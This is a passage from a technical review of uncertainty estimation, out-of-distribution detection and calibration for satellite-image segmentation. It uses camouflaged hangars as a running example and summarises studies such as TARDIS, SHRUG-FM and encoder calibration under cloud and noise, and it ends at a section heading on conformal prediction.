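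For an ambiguous roof, a stochastic segmentation network (SSN) could offer an analyst one mask with a complete hangar and another with continuous woodland, though Monteiro and colleagues tested the method on medical scans, including lung scans that four radiologists had outlined differently. SSNs model aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the data. If the training labels never connect a foliage-like appearance with hangars, the sampled masks will probably all show trees. *Flow Stochastic Segmentation Networks* (2025) extends the approach to more complex dependencies between pixels.

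### Can the two kinds be separated in practice?

The formula for mutual information always produces two numbers, but they may not measure the two kinds of uncertainty. Kahl and colleagues tested this on computer-generated spheres and cubes. They blurred the spheres' borders and simulated three annotators to create ambiguity, then changed colours, shapes and positions to create unfamiliar scenes. The separation worked on these images but not reliably on real data. In their version of the formula, the members' average entropy represents aleatoric uncertainty only for images from the training distribution, and images of disguised sites often fall outside it.

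Valdenegro-Toro (2022) found in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* that learning one kind of uncertainty affected the other, and that aleatoric estimates were unreliable outside the training distribution. Ensembles were best at separating the two kinds. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) reports that neither the entropy formula nor a common alternative, which adds random noise to the class scores, could separate them. It also warns that strict regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its training data, can make epistemic uncertainty show up as aleatoric.

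*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) compared nineteen approaches and found none that estimated aleatoric uncertainty very accurately, but judged the best measures of overall uncertainty ready for use. Its tests used ordinary photographs, so that judgement does not extend to disguised sites. Low mutual information does not show that the model has learned about the scene, because the ensemble's members may share the same gap in their training.

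### Tests on crop and forest maps

Rey and colleagues compared several of these methods on satellite images. They measured overall doubt because the two kinds are hard to separate in practice. They used two datasets of Sentinel-2 images, cut into tiles 1,280 m wide. PASTIS contains 2,433 image series from France, with reliable labels for 18 crops. ForTy contains about 200,000 samples from around the world, labelled by forest type and other land cover. Its labels come from more than 20 sources and vary in quality.

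On PASTIS, the team trained three network designs. U-TAE and UNET3D rely largely on convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels, while TSViT is a transformer, which can relate distant patches directly. Each design had a plain version, an SSN version and an ensemble of five. On ForTy, the team tested only TSViT. The table gives TSViT's mIoU out of 100.

| TSViT version | PASTIS | ForTy | Parameters, relative to plain version |
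|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 64.8 | 66.0 | 1 |
| SSN | 65.4 | 67.1 | about 1.01 |
| Ensemble of five | 66.2 | 68.4 | 5 |

Rey and colleagues flagged every pixel whose doubt exceeded a threshold and measured precision and recall at different thresholds. All the methods had limited success. The ensemble made the best masks, but its scores were no better at finding wrong pixels. One minus the top probability consistently did better than entropy, although the difference was small for TSViT. Network design mattered far more than the choice of score or version, and the transformer was clearly best.

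Two measures of disagreement, the variance between ensemble members and the variation between the SSN's sampled masks, did worse than either. One likely reason is that many of the errors were on crops that look alike. Such crops may be ambiguous to every ensemble member in the same way, as in the roof-edge example.

The scores were much better at ranking whole images. Their average over each tile was strongly related to the tile's mIoU, so an operator could use it to decide which crop maps to check first, even though the pixel scores would not reliably locate the errors.

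### What training on noise did to the scores

Rey and colleagues also added random noise to parts of the images. In one PASTIS test, they gave each sufficiently large field a one-in-five chance of receiving noise, which affected an average of 17.5% of pixels per image. In another test, on both datasets, they added noise to one or two elliptical areas per image. At a noise level of 1, the noise in each band has the same standard deviation as the training images in that band.

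The aim was to find the noisy pixels, whether or not the model had labelled them correctly. Entropy did this better than one minus the top probability, although it had done worse at finding errors. The best type of model also changed, with ensembles generally doing best on PASTIS, while on ForTy the SSN came first and the ensembles last. The scoring was somewhat lenient, because it did not penalise high doubt on clean pixels that the model had mislabelled.

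In examples from ForTy, noise stood out in the entropy map when it covered a uniform area, but not when it covered a complex mix of land cover. An odd-looking roof may also be easier to flag in a field than in a crowded industrial district, though the experiment did not include buildings at that scale.

Training on noisy images restored accuracy. With field-shaped noise at level 0.25, the plain TSViT's mIoU fell from 64.8 to 59.8. Training with the same noise raised it to 64.3, and raised the SSN's mIoU from 59.7 to 65.3.

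But that training also made the noise harder to detect. When the test noise was as strong as the training noise, the doubt scores on noisy pixels approached those on clean ones. Noisy areas were also hard to find when the test noise was weaker, and they stood out only when it was well above the training level.

Training a model on a disturbance can therefore remove the sign of that disturbance. Losing the sign did little harm in this experiment, because the model went back to labelling most of the affected pixels about as well as before.

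Rey and colleagues did not test camouflage, so extending this result to disguise is an inference. A segmentation model retrained on netted hangars might find more of them, as the vehicle detector of Stein and colleagues did after training on edited camouflage, but stop marking the ones it still misses as doubtful. It might also stop flagging the net itself, which can be useful to an analyst even when the mask is right. Nets could affect the model differently from random noise, because owners put them on particular buildings. A developer can check by comparing doubt scores on netted sites before and after retraining.

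### Recent tests on foundation models

A foundation model is a large network that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. In *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation*, Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich (2026) attached a new decoder to the encoder of SAM 2, a general-purpose segmentation model, and trained the combination on street scenes. They then tested it on clear scenes and on similar scenes with artificial fog.

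Every pixel whose entropy exceeded the median for its image was flagged. This flagged about half of each image, so random scores would catch about half of the errors.

| Method | mIoU, clear | Wrong pixels flagged, clear | Wrong pixels flagged, fog | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 76.6 | 76% | 80% | 59 ms |
| Test-time augmentation | 76.8 | 81% | 77% | 203 ms |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 10 runs | 76.1 | 80% | 81% | 656 ms |
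| Sub-ensemble, 10 decoders | 74.4 | 92% | 89% | 315 ms |
| Evidential network | 70.8 | 51% | 67% | 73 ms |

The sub-ensemble flagged the most errors, but it took five times as long as the plain model and made slightly worse masks. Monte Carlo dropout was the slowest and only a little better than the plain model. The evidential network was fast, but in clear scenes its flags were hardly better than chance. The ranking also changed with the data. The plain model caught the most errors on indoor scenes (81%), and test-time augmentation caught the most in artificial rain (84%).

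Smith and Ferrie (2026), in *U-SEG*, also found that no method was best everywhere. They tested 39 configurations on real and simulated driving scenes, with three encoders. One encoder, the foundation model DINOv2, had no consistent advantage, though they had difficulty training it. They recommend starting with a plain model and agree with Kahl and colleagues that test-time augmentation is a simple and effective standard approach.

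Some of Smith and Ferrie's configurations used earlier video frames as additional ensemble members. These configurations were very good at flagging images with an added unfamiliar object, partly because the object was missing from the earlier frames. Archived satellite images could help in a similar way, since the predicted label of a newly netted hangar may change between dates even if each prediction is confident. Seasonal changes and ordinary construction would also cause disagreements, and the method fails if the site was already under a net in the oldest image.

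*Towards Integrating Uncertainty for Domain-Agnostic Segmentation* (Brouwers, Xing and Timans, 2025) reports the closest of these tests to camouflage. It applied four methods to SAM 2 on eight datasets, one of which consists of camouflaged objects in ordinary photographs. The doubt maps that correlated most strongly with the errors came from a Laplace approximation, which treats the weights of the network's last layer as uncertain and samples several versions of them.

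This is encouraging but limited evidence for disguised sites. Brouwers and colleagues gave the model a box around each target, so it did not have to detect the camouflaged object itself. An analyst looking for an unknown hangar has no such box. Feeding the doubt map back into the model also did not improve the masks. On the camouflaged objects, mean IoU was 82.8 without this step, 82.4 with the doubt map and 82.5 with a constant map that contained no information.

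### From pixel scores to a scene score

An analyst with thousands of images needs one score per image to decide which to open first. Pooling combines the pixel scores into an image score, usually by averaging, but it can hide a small site even when the pixel scores are good.

Suppose a striped hangar in the invented tile has an entropy of 0.90 bits at each of its 2,400 pixels, while the other 37,600 pixels have 0.08 bits each. A second tile has no hangar and shows rough ground, with 0.15 bits at every pixel. In a third tile, a net makes the hangar look exactly like woodland, so every pixel has 0.08 bits.

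| Pooling rule | Striped hangar | Rough ground | Netted hangar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all pixels | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Average of the most doubtful 10% | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Highest average in any patch of 20 by 20 pixels | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

The plain average ranks the rough ground above the striped hangar. The hangar affects the average even less in larger images. A scene 10 km square at 0.5 m per pixel has 400 million pixels, so the striped hangar would raise its average by about 0.000005 bits. The other two rules rank the striped hangar first, but no rule can pick out the netted hangar, because its pixel scores are already low.

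Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues (2026), in *Better than Average*, compared pooling rules in ten tests with unfamiliar images. Most were medical or microscope images, but one test used street scenes and another used crops and weeds. The plain average was close to guessing in six of the ten tests, but did well when doubt rose across much of the image. The highest-patch rule avoids dilution in the invented example, but in these tests it often behaved like the average. It did better when the doubt was concentrated in unfamiliar microorganisms. On a large satellite scene, the highest-patch rule could also respond to any small confusing area, such as a construction site.

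Averaging the scores separately for each predicted class, excluding the background, was among the best rules for detecting unfamiliar images. It may work less well for disguised sites because it depends on the predicted mask. If the model labels the striped roof "building", the roof's high scores dominate the building average. But if it labels the roof "vegetation", and 30,000 pixels of the tile carry that label, the vegetation average is only about 0.15 bits.

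Guarino and colleagues also combined several pooling rules, including measures of whether the doubt forms clusters or follows edges. They fitted a probability distribution to the results for familiar images, then flagged images whose combination of results was unlikely under that distribution. This method was among the best overall, but it needs a large and representative set of familiar images.

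These results are consistent with Rey and colleagues' success with simple averages, which were used to predict the quality of an entire crop or forest map, to which every part of the tile contributes. Mislabelling a single hangar would have little effect on the quality of such a map. If a site's location is already known, a program could instead average the scores within the building's outline from an earlier mask. The striped hangar would then score 0.90 bits regardless of the size of the scene.

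## How can a model tell that a scene is unlike its training images?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection scores how much an input differs from the training data, which is separate from how uncertain its label is. The edge of a roof is hard to label even though roof edges are common in training images. A model may also label a bomber covered in tyres "vehicle" with a confidence of 0.95, even though the bomber looks unlike its training images. Some OOD detectors don't use the predicted label.

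The energy score is the logarithm of exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_K), where the s values are the class scores. A low value suggests that the input matches every class poorly. Class scores of 3, 1 and 0 give an energy score of 3.2, and scores of −7, −9 and −10 give −6.8, although softmax gives both pixels the same probabilities. Ekim and colleagues tested the energy score on land-cover classes withheld from training and found it no better than ordinary confidence, with an average AUROC of 0.89 against 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing. Most other detectors use the network's internal embeddings or the image itself.

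### Distance in embedding space

Images that a network treats as similar usually have similar embeddings. A developer can therefore sort the embeddings of the training images into clusters, find the centre of each cluster, and measure how far a new image lies from the nearest centre. Some clusters are more spread out than others, so Gonzalez-Calabuig, Cohrs and colleagues (2025), in *SHRUG-FM*, divide this distance by the average distance of the training images in that cluster:

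ratio = distance to the nearest centre / average training distance in that cluster.

Suppose the training images in a cluster of rural scenes lie on average 4 units from its centre.

| Invented scene | Distance from centre | Ratio | Above a threshold of 1.6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average training image | 4 | 1.00 | No |
| Hangar with odd-looking stripes | 10 | 2.50 | Yes |
| Hangar under an ordinary-looking net | 3.8 | 0.95 | No |

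The netted hangar is closer to the centre than the average training image, so no useful threshold can flag it.

The threshold of 1.6 comes from familiar scenes that the developer kept out of training. The training images would give too low a threshold because the cluster centres were fitted to them. If 50 of 1,000 held-out scenes have a ratio above 1.6, the detector will flag about 5% of familiar scenes, with a sampling error of roughly 1.4 percentage points either way. This procedure sets the false alarm rate on familiar scenes, but measuring the share of disguised sites that the detector will catch requires images of disguised sites.

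Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues also use one of several variants of this distance, the nearest centroid distance deficit (NCDD). It subtracts the nearest centre's ratio from each of the other centres' ratios and adds up the differences. With three clusters, ratios of 0.95, 3 and 3.5 give an NCDD of 4.6, while 2.5, 3 and 3.5 give 1.5. The lower value means the image does not clearly belong to any cluster.

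The Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much the training images vary in each direction. A shift of 2 units counts as 4 if the standard deviation in that direction is 0.5, but only as 0.5 if the standard deviation is 4. The distance is also a simple density estimate. If the training embeddings follow a normal distribution, the logarithm of their density at a point is a constant minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance, so ranking images by distance also ranks them by rarity.

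Analysts of hyperspectral images have long measured how unusual single pixels are. The Reed-Xiaoli (RX) detector does this by applying the Mahalanobis distance to each pixel's spectrum, as described in *Nonnegative-Constrained Joint Collaborative Representation with Union Dictionary for Hyperspectral Anomaly Detection* (2022). Rubaiyat, Vincent and Olson (2025) explain in *Improved Hyperspectral Anomaly Detection via Unsupervised Subspace Modeling* that detectors of this family look for spectra that are unusual against the background of the image. A green net that reflects less near-infrared light than the surrounding trees could therefore stand out, even if the training images included many such nets.

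A nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance to the closest training images instead of using clusters. It makes no assumption about the shape of the data, but the user needs the embeddings of the whole training set, which developers of large encoders do not always publish. Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues chose 64 cluster centres partly because they are easy to store and share.

All these distances can reveal a change only if the encoder reacts to it. Lehmann and colleagues compared embeddings of clean images with embeddings of the same images under simulated cloud, noise and blur. On a scale where 1 means the images kept the same arrangement relative to one another, encoders trained on Earth-observation data averaged about 0.82 and those trained on everyday photographs about 0.61. This difference is a reason to test a distance detector separately with each encoder. It doesn't prove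 that the detector would fail with the Earth-observation encoders, because the measure ignores some kinds of movement in the embeddings.

### A classifier trained on surrogate labels

Ekim and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise withheld land cover, using images labelled as familiar or new. Such labels are usually missing in practice, so their method, TARDIS, uses guesses called surrogate labels instead. TARDIS needs a trained model, some familiar images and a batch of unlabelled images from wherever the model will be used.

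1. The program runs all the images through the model and condenses the activations of one layer into a single list of numbers per image.
2. It sorts these lists into many small clusters.
3. It labels a cluster familiar if at least 10% of its images come from the familiar set, and unfamiliar otherwise.
4. It trains a simple classifier on these labels, which then scores new images.

The third step could be a problem for rare disguises. If one image in a cluster of ten is familiar, the other nine also count as familiar, so a single striped hangar clustered with ordinary farmyards would train the classifier to treat stripes as familiar.

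Ekim and colleagues tested TARDIS in 17 set-ups. In each of ten, they withheld one land-cover class from EuroSAT, and in another they trained on Western Europe and tested on Eastern Europe. In the other six, the model had to segment buildings in xBD, a set of satellite images taken before and after disasters at resolutions finer than 0.8 m. These six are the closest to military sites in scale and task, although two of them use the same pair of Californian wildfires with the roles reversed, and their figures are identical.

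TARDIS came close to the upper bound, a classifier trained on the true labels, in 13 of the 17 set-ups. "Close" means that the difference in AUROC over ten measurements was not statistically significant. The count therefore measures how well the guessed labels replace the true ones, not how often TARDIS finds unfamiliar images. Withheld highways count among the 13 because TARDIS scored 0.56 and the classifier trained on true labels scored only 0.63. A Nepalese flood does not count, although TARDIS scored 0.98 on it, because the other classifier scored 0.99. For a second measure of error, the text reports no significant difference in any of the 17 set-ups, but the results table marks only 16 that way.

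It is less clear how TARDIS compares with simpler detectors. Ekim and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.95 for TARDIS on the withheld classes, compared with 0.90 for ordinary confidence and 0.85 for the Mahalanobis distance. But their ten separate results for TARDIS average 0.88, which would place it below ordinary confidence. They also used the true labels to choose the best layer for each test, and a user in the field would not have those labels. The choice of layer matters a great deal because no single layer was best in every test.

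### Three signals for disaster maps

An unfamiliar image is not necessarily one that the model gets wrong. SHRUG-FM tries to predict failure directly by combining three kinds of signal:

- Input signals describe the place, including its elevation, slope and land cover, and how many of the encoder's training images came from nearby.
- Embedding signals are the distance ratio and the NCDD.
- Task signals are the average entropy and the mutual information of an ensemble.

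A decision tree, at most three questions deep, combines the signals and either accepts or withholds the mask. Its advantage is that a person can see why the tree withheld a mask.

Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues tested the system on maps of burn scars, floods and landslides at resolutions of 10 to 30 m. They counted a mask as a failure if its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was below 0.6, or below 0.5 for landslides. Coverage is the share of images accepted, and risk is the share of accepted images whose masks are failures. The figures below are from the April 2026 version.

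| Risk | Burn scars | Floods | Landslides |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images accepted | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Half accepted, SHRUG-FM | 0.090 | 0.107 | 0.425 |
| Half accepted, mutual information only | 0.137 | 0.108 | 0.412 |
| Three quarters accepted, SHRUG-FM | 0.223 | 0.149 | 0.471 |
| Three quarters accepted, best single score | 0.203 | 0.139 | 0.471 |

The full system's clearest gain was on burn scars at half coverage, where its risk of 0.090 means about 12 failures among the accepted half of the 263 test images, compared with 18 for mutual information. Elsewhere a single score did as well as the full system or better. At three-quarters coverage, the NCDD alone did better on burn scars, while mutual information did better on floods and equally well on landslides. The landslide test had only 68 images, so one more or one fewer failure changes the risk at half coverage by about 0.03.

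The team also retrained the tree without some of the signals. The scores below summarise risk over all levels of coverage, and lower is better. Accepting images at random would give a score about equal to the failure rate in the first row above.

| Signals used | Burn scars | Floods | Landslides |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 0.160 | 0.114 | 0.392 |
| No input signals | 0.130 | 0.104 | 0.381 |
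| Task signals only | 0.138 | 0.104 | 0.412 |
| Embedding signals only | 0.198 | 0.210 | 0.494 |
| Input signals only | 0.351 | 0.205 | 0.604 |

Removing the input signals improved the average result on all three tasks. Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues suggest that these signals add noise when there is little training data, but keep them because people can interpret them. The task signals contributed most to performance. Embedding distance alone was no better than chance for floods, and adding it to the task signals improved results on the other two tasks only slightly, within the variation between training runs.

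This only weakly supports using distance to find wrong masks, but an analyst may want to know about a strange roof even when the mask is right. The tests also used natural disasters, and the TARDIS tests used disasters and land cover, so neither included anyone trying to deceive the model. The input signals would be useless for disguised sites, because covering a hangar doesn't change the slope of the ground or the number of training images from the region. The decision tree would also need labelled examples of failed masks from disguised sites.

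### Reconstruction error

Another approach is to train a generative model on ordinary scenes and measure how accurately it reconstructs a new one. An autoencoder compresses the image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds it from them. A diffusion model is trained to remove noise, so it can be tested by adding noise to the image and having the model remove it. A large difference between the reconstruction and the original suggests that the scene contains something the model has not learned to reproduce.

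Le Bellier and Audebert (2024), in *Detecting Out-Of-Distribution Earth Observation Images with Diffusion Models*, compared several detectors on colour satellite images of Germany and Louisiana. Their method, ODEED, adds and removes noise by a fixed rule instead of at random. They trained the models only on images from before a flood. Each cell gives the AUROC for the German images, then for the Louisiana images.

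| Detector | Before or after the flood | Visible flooding or none | Home region or the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary confidence | 0.53, 0.41 | 0.67, 0.61 | 0.70, 0.48 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.52, 0.76 | 0.70, 0.54 | 0.94, 0.81 |
| Autoencoder, pixel error | 0.28, 0.26 | 0.58, 0.69 | 0.85, 0.28 |
| ODEED, pixel error | 0.66, 0.69 | 0.84, 0.87 | 0.41, 0.61 |
| ODEED, perceptual error | 0.88, 0.95 | 0.75, 0.64 | 0.54, 0.68 |

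No detector was best in every test. ODEED was best for floods but poor at recognising a new region, where nearest neighbours did well. The better measure of error also depended on the type of change. Pixel error worked better for flooding, which affects part of an image, so it is the more natural choice for a single altered building. Perceptual error, which compares images more as people do, worked better for the overall change in appearance between the two dates.

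The autoencoder scored far below 0.5 in the first test, which means it reconstructed the unfamiliar images better than the familiar ones, possibly because smooth surfaces are easy to reconstruct even when they are unfamiliar. A plain tarpaulin over a cluttered yard might also lower the reconstruction error.

Rouet-Leduc and Hulbert (2025), in *Anomaly detection in satellite imagery through temporal inpainting*, compare a place with its own past. Their network predicts a hidden part of a new image from the rest of that image and recent Sentinel-2 images. In 150 tests with artificial changes, using the prediction error to detect the changes gave an average AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for the RX detector and 0.80 for the median of earlier images. The method also detected a fissure that opened through olive groves in the Turkish earthquake of February 2023.

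This could help with disguises that look ordinary, since a wood that appears where a hangar stood last month would match the prediction poorly. But the input sequence spans only about a month, so if a camouflage net has been up for longer, the network's prediction will include it.

### Marking unknown pixels

Anomaly segmentation shows an analyst which parts of an image are unfamiliar, which a score for the whole image cannot do. It produces a second mask, in which each pixel is 0 if it belongs to a known class and 1 if it does not. *Open-World Panoptic Segmentation* (Sodano, Magistri and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from harder tasks that also sort the unknown pixels into new classes or separate objects. In anomaly segmentation, a striped hangar and a tyre-covered bomber would both be marked "unknown".

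Most of the research is on road scenes. Sodano and colleagues offer a benchmark of 800 street images with more than 50 kinds of object absent from the usual training set. In *Open-World Semantic Segmentation with Sensitivity Modeling*, Varvarigos, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026) argue that distances to class averages can miss small objects with odd local texture, and they add a network component to detect it. The gain was modest. On a set of driving images, a threshold that caught 95% of the unknown pixels also flagged 65% of the known ones, down from 67% without the addition.

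*Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation* (Reichard, Brasch and colleagues, 2025) reports a corresponding figure of 15% on a different set of 60 road images. The method compares each part of the image with the names of the known classes, cuts out the region that fits none of them well, and searches for a word that does fit. The operator of an ordinary open-vocabulary model has to think of "tyres" in advance, but this method could in principle find the word without being given it.

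Both methods would need changes before anyone used them on satellite images. They rescale their scores within each image, so even an ordinary image has pixels at the top of the scale. Reichard and colleagues start from the most uncertain 10% of every image and rely on a later step to reject regions that turn out to be known. That suits a test set in which every image contains a strange object. Most satellite tiles contain none, so a fixed scale taken from held-out familiar scenes would probably be safer.

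### One building in a large scene

Averaging embeddings over a whole image can hide a small site, as averaging doubt scores does. Suppose the invented hangar covers 6% of its tile, and painting stripes on it moves the embeddings of its patches by 10 units but does not change the others. The tile's average embedding then moves by only 0.6 units. If it was 4 units from the cluster centre before, it is now at most 4.6 units away, for a ratio of 1.15, well below the threshold of 1.6.

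Keeping each activation's highest value instead of its average avoids this dilution. Ekim and colleagues adopted this rule because it worked best on most of the EuroSAT tests. On the sharper xBD images, however, averaging was much better in three of the four reported comparisons, probably because a disaster in another country changes the whole scene. A rule chosen on such tests may not suit an image in which only a single roof is unusual.

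The reconstruction method of Rouet-Leduc and Hulbert has a similar limit. Its score is the 95th percentile of the errors within a circle of up to about 7,850 pixels. An object that covers less than 5% of the circle (about 390 pixels, or nearly 4 hectares at 10 m resolution) may therefore leave the score almost unchanged. Boeing's disguised Plant 2, at about 10 hectares, would be large enough to affect the score, but the invented hangar, at 6 pixels, is well below that size. A person looking at the map of errors might still notice the hangar if the sensor recorded it clearly enough.

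The obvious remedy is to score each patch separately. *Earth Embeddings* (2026) describes ready-made embeddings that would allow this, for image patches and even for single pixels. The threshold must also change, because one that flags 5% of familiar patches would flag about 31 of the invented tile's 625 patches even if the tile contained nothing unusual. A developer who wants to flag only one familiar tile in twenty should record the highest patch score in each held-out tile and set the threshold from those scores.

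### Harmless novelty

Even a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector would raise many alarms unrelated to disguise, because scenes can differ from the training images for many other reasons. Ekim and colleagues ran TARDIS on 1,200 random places around the world, using a model that maps the boundaries of farm fields. TARDIS flagged mostly deserts and polar regions. These alarms were correct, since the model had learned from farmland, and useful to someone mapping crops, but an analyst looking for camouflage would have to discard them.

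Suppose an analyst receives 10,000 scenes. Of these, 20 contain an odd-looking disguise, 500 are unfamiliar but harmless, and the rest are familiar. The detector flags 90% of each unfamiliar group.

| Familiar scenes flagged | Disguises flagged | Harmless novelties flagged | Familiar scenes flagged in error | Disguises among all alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 | 450 | 474 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 18 | 450 | 95 | 3.2% |
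| None | 18 | 450 | 0 | 3.8% |

Separating familiar from unfamiliar scenes more accurately would barely reduce the remaining alarms, because the scenes that trigger them really are unfamiliar. The analyst needs another way to recognise the harmless scenes, and the number of alarms that is tolerable depends on how much work each check takes.

Snow is fairly easy to deal with because other software can identify it. Rouet-Leduc and Hulbert exclude pixels that the satellite's own classification marks as snow, cloud or water. As a result, the detector does not check a snow-covered airfield until the snow melts.

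A new sensor can trigger an alarm on every image and also make the detector itself unreliable. Kondylatos, Bountos and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of Representation Uncertainty in Earth Observation*, trained a small network to predict from an image's embedding how large the model's error would be. Its predictions carried over well to new places and tasks, but were best when the new images had about the same resolution as the training images. Resetting the threshold may be enough after a smaller change. When Le Bellier and Audebert used a diffusion model trained on Germany to detect flooding in Louisiana, all the scores shifted, but they still ranked images from before and after the flood as well as a local model's scores did. The operator would need some familiar images from the new region or sensor to find the new threshold.

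Construction is harder to filter out. It produces bare soil, tarpaulins, scaffolding and half-finished roofs, often at the bases an analyst is watching. A tarpaulin over building materials can look the same from above as one over a missile launcher.

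## When does the warning stay silent?

The doubt and novelty scores from the last two sections are useful only if they rise when a disguise makes the segmentation mask wrong. They can stay low because the model is overconfident on changed images, the disguise looks like an ordinary scene, or the site's owner chose the disguise to keep them low.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the pixels that it labels with a confidence of 0.8, 80% should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap. A program sorts N predictions into bins by confidence and calculates

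ECE = sum over bins of (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b. Suppose a model labels 600 pixels with a confidence of 0.95 and gets 90% of them right, and labels 400 pixels with a confidence of 0.70 and gets 60% right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. Underconfidence could produce the same figure, so researchers also report average confidence minus average accuracy, which is positive for an overconfident model. Here it is 0.85 − 0.78, again 0.07.

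ECE is an average, so a rare site barely affects it. Lehmann and colleagues point out that a model can be calibrated by giving every input the base rate, even though its output then doesn't distinguish one input from another. In the invented set of 100,000 patches, the model misses 60% of the hangars after their owners cover them with nets, yet the vegetation-like patches add only about 0.012 to the ECE.

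### Confidence under cloud, noise and blur

Lehmann and colleagues tested how confidence changes when satellite images get worse. They used 16 encoders with fixed parameters: eight trained on satellite or aerial images, seven on everyday photographs, and one untrained baseline. They trained a simple classifier on each encoder with clean images from four datasets. They then simulated cloud with shadows, sensor noise and motion blur, each at five strengths.

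| Test images | Accuracy, all 16 encoders | ECE, Earth-observation encoders | ECE, photograph encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Moderate cloud | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Heaviest cloud | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Moderate noise | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Heaviest noise | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Moderate blur | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Heaviest blur | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

Almost every model became overconfident. Under the heaviest cloud, an ECE of 0.56 with an accuracy of about 0.15 implies an average confidence of roughly 0.7. Low accuracy was to be expected because that cloud covered the whole image, but a calibrated model's confidence would have been close to its accuracy.

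Calibration on clean images barely predicted calibration under cloud. The correlation between the encoders' calibration rankings on clean and cloudy images was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Swin-Tiny, an encoder trained on everyday photographs, had the highest ECE of all 16 on clean images and the lowest, 0.09, under moderate cloud.

These disturbances change the whole image, whereas stripes change one roof, so the figures don't predict how confident a model would be about a striped hangar. They show that when an image changes in an obvious way, a model's confidence may fall less than its accuracy.

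### The segmentation results

Lehmann and colleagues tested segmentation separately, with 15 of the encoders and five datasets of clouds, land cover, farm fields and buildings. They applied only noise and blur. One dataset labels real clouds, so adding simulated cloud would have made those labels wrong.

At the strongest blur, the ECE over pixels was on average 4.8 times its clean value for the Earth-observation encoders and 3.5 times for the photograph encoders. At the strongest noise, the figures were 8.3 and 7.3. The masks got worse by similar amounts in both groups. Under moderate noise, the encoders ranked differently than on clean images, both by calibration and by mIoU. Every encoder had the same type of decoder, so the results might differ with another type.

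The main analysis excluded a sixth dataset, of buildings at 4 m per pixel. The buildings were only a few pixels wide, and all 15 encoders scored within 0.03 mIoU of one another because a model could score well using the background alone. A test of small hangars in large scenes would have the same problem.

### Why were the Earth-observation encoders more overconfident?

In the classification tests, the two groups of encoders were equally well calibrated on clean images, but the Earth-observation encoders had a higher average expected calibration error (ECE) in all 15 combinations of disturbance and strength. The gap also appeared under noise and blur, so it can't be due only to developers often leaving cloudy images out of the training data for such encoders.

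Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the cause is the rigidity described in the previous section. If an encoder's embeddings hardly change when the image gets worse, the classifier's confidence hardly falls. Encoders with more rigid embeddings tended to show larger increases in ECE. The correlation was positive in all 15 conditions, but statistically significant in only six. The team also counted images whose embedding had moved more than the median distance but which the classifier still labelled wrongly with a confidence above 0.9. These made up about 14% of the test images for Earth-observation encoders and 6% for photograph encoders.

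This is a hypothesis based on correlations, and Panopticon is a clear exception. That encoder, trained on images from many kinds of satellite sensor, had rigid embeddings but was the least overconfident by this count. The two groups also differ in architecture, size and training method. Developers of photograph encoders often blur and recolour the training images, which may have prepared those encoders for such disturbances. The team never retrained a whole encoder for a task, so it is unclear whether full retraining would reduce the overconfidence.

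### Attempts at repair

Temperature scaling divides every class score by a number T before the softmax. With T = 2, the scores of 3, 1 and 0 on the hangar roof give a confidence of 0.63 instead of 0.84, and the label stays the same. A developer chooses T to make the model well calibrated on held-out images. Lehmann and colleagues used 400 clean images per dataset, since a developer rarely has examples of the disturbance in advance. However, a value of T that suits clean images does not indicate how far confidence should fall under cloud. Under moderate cloud, the scaling left the Earth-observation encoders' ECE at 0.40 and raised that of the photograph encoders from 0.24 to 0.25.

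Averaging five classifiers helped somewhat, lowering the expected calibration error (ECE) of the Clay encoder under moderate cloud from 0.50 to about 0.45. With the Prithvi encoder, averaging lowered ECE by 0.026 under moderate cloud but raised it by 0.027 under the heaviest cloud. In each case, the five classifiers shared one frozen encoder, which limits how much they can disagree, so five separately trained encoders might do better.

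The team also replaced the simple classifier with a Gaussian process, which estimates a range of functions from embeddings to labels instead of a single one. This roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108. An operator who rarely sees severe cloud would therefore get worse calibration on most days.

Withholding the least confident answers did not solve the problem either. On clean images, dropping the least confident tenth of answers raised the accuracy of the rest. This gain shrank towards zero as cloud or noise increased, and became slightly negative for a few encoders. Withholding answers works only if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones, which was often not the case under cloud or noise. The tests of all these remedies covered only classification, not segmentation.

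Lehmann and colleagues propose basing warnings on the embeddings instead of the model's confidence. Earlier results cast doubt on whether this would identify wrong masks. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) segmented simulated street scenes while gradually adding darkness and rain. They tested how well each uncertainty measure ranked wrong pixels above correct ones, with 0.5 being no better than guessing. The plain model's entropy scored 0.85. Two methods that measure how unusual an embedding is scored 0.74 and 0.47, although methods of this type are good at recognising unfamiliar images.

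Postels and colleagues also describe feature collapse, in which a network discards information its training task does not require, so an unfamiliar object can get the same embedding as a familiar one.

### Why conformal prediction loses its guarantee

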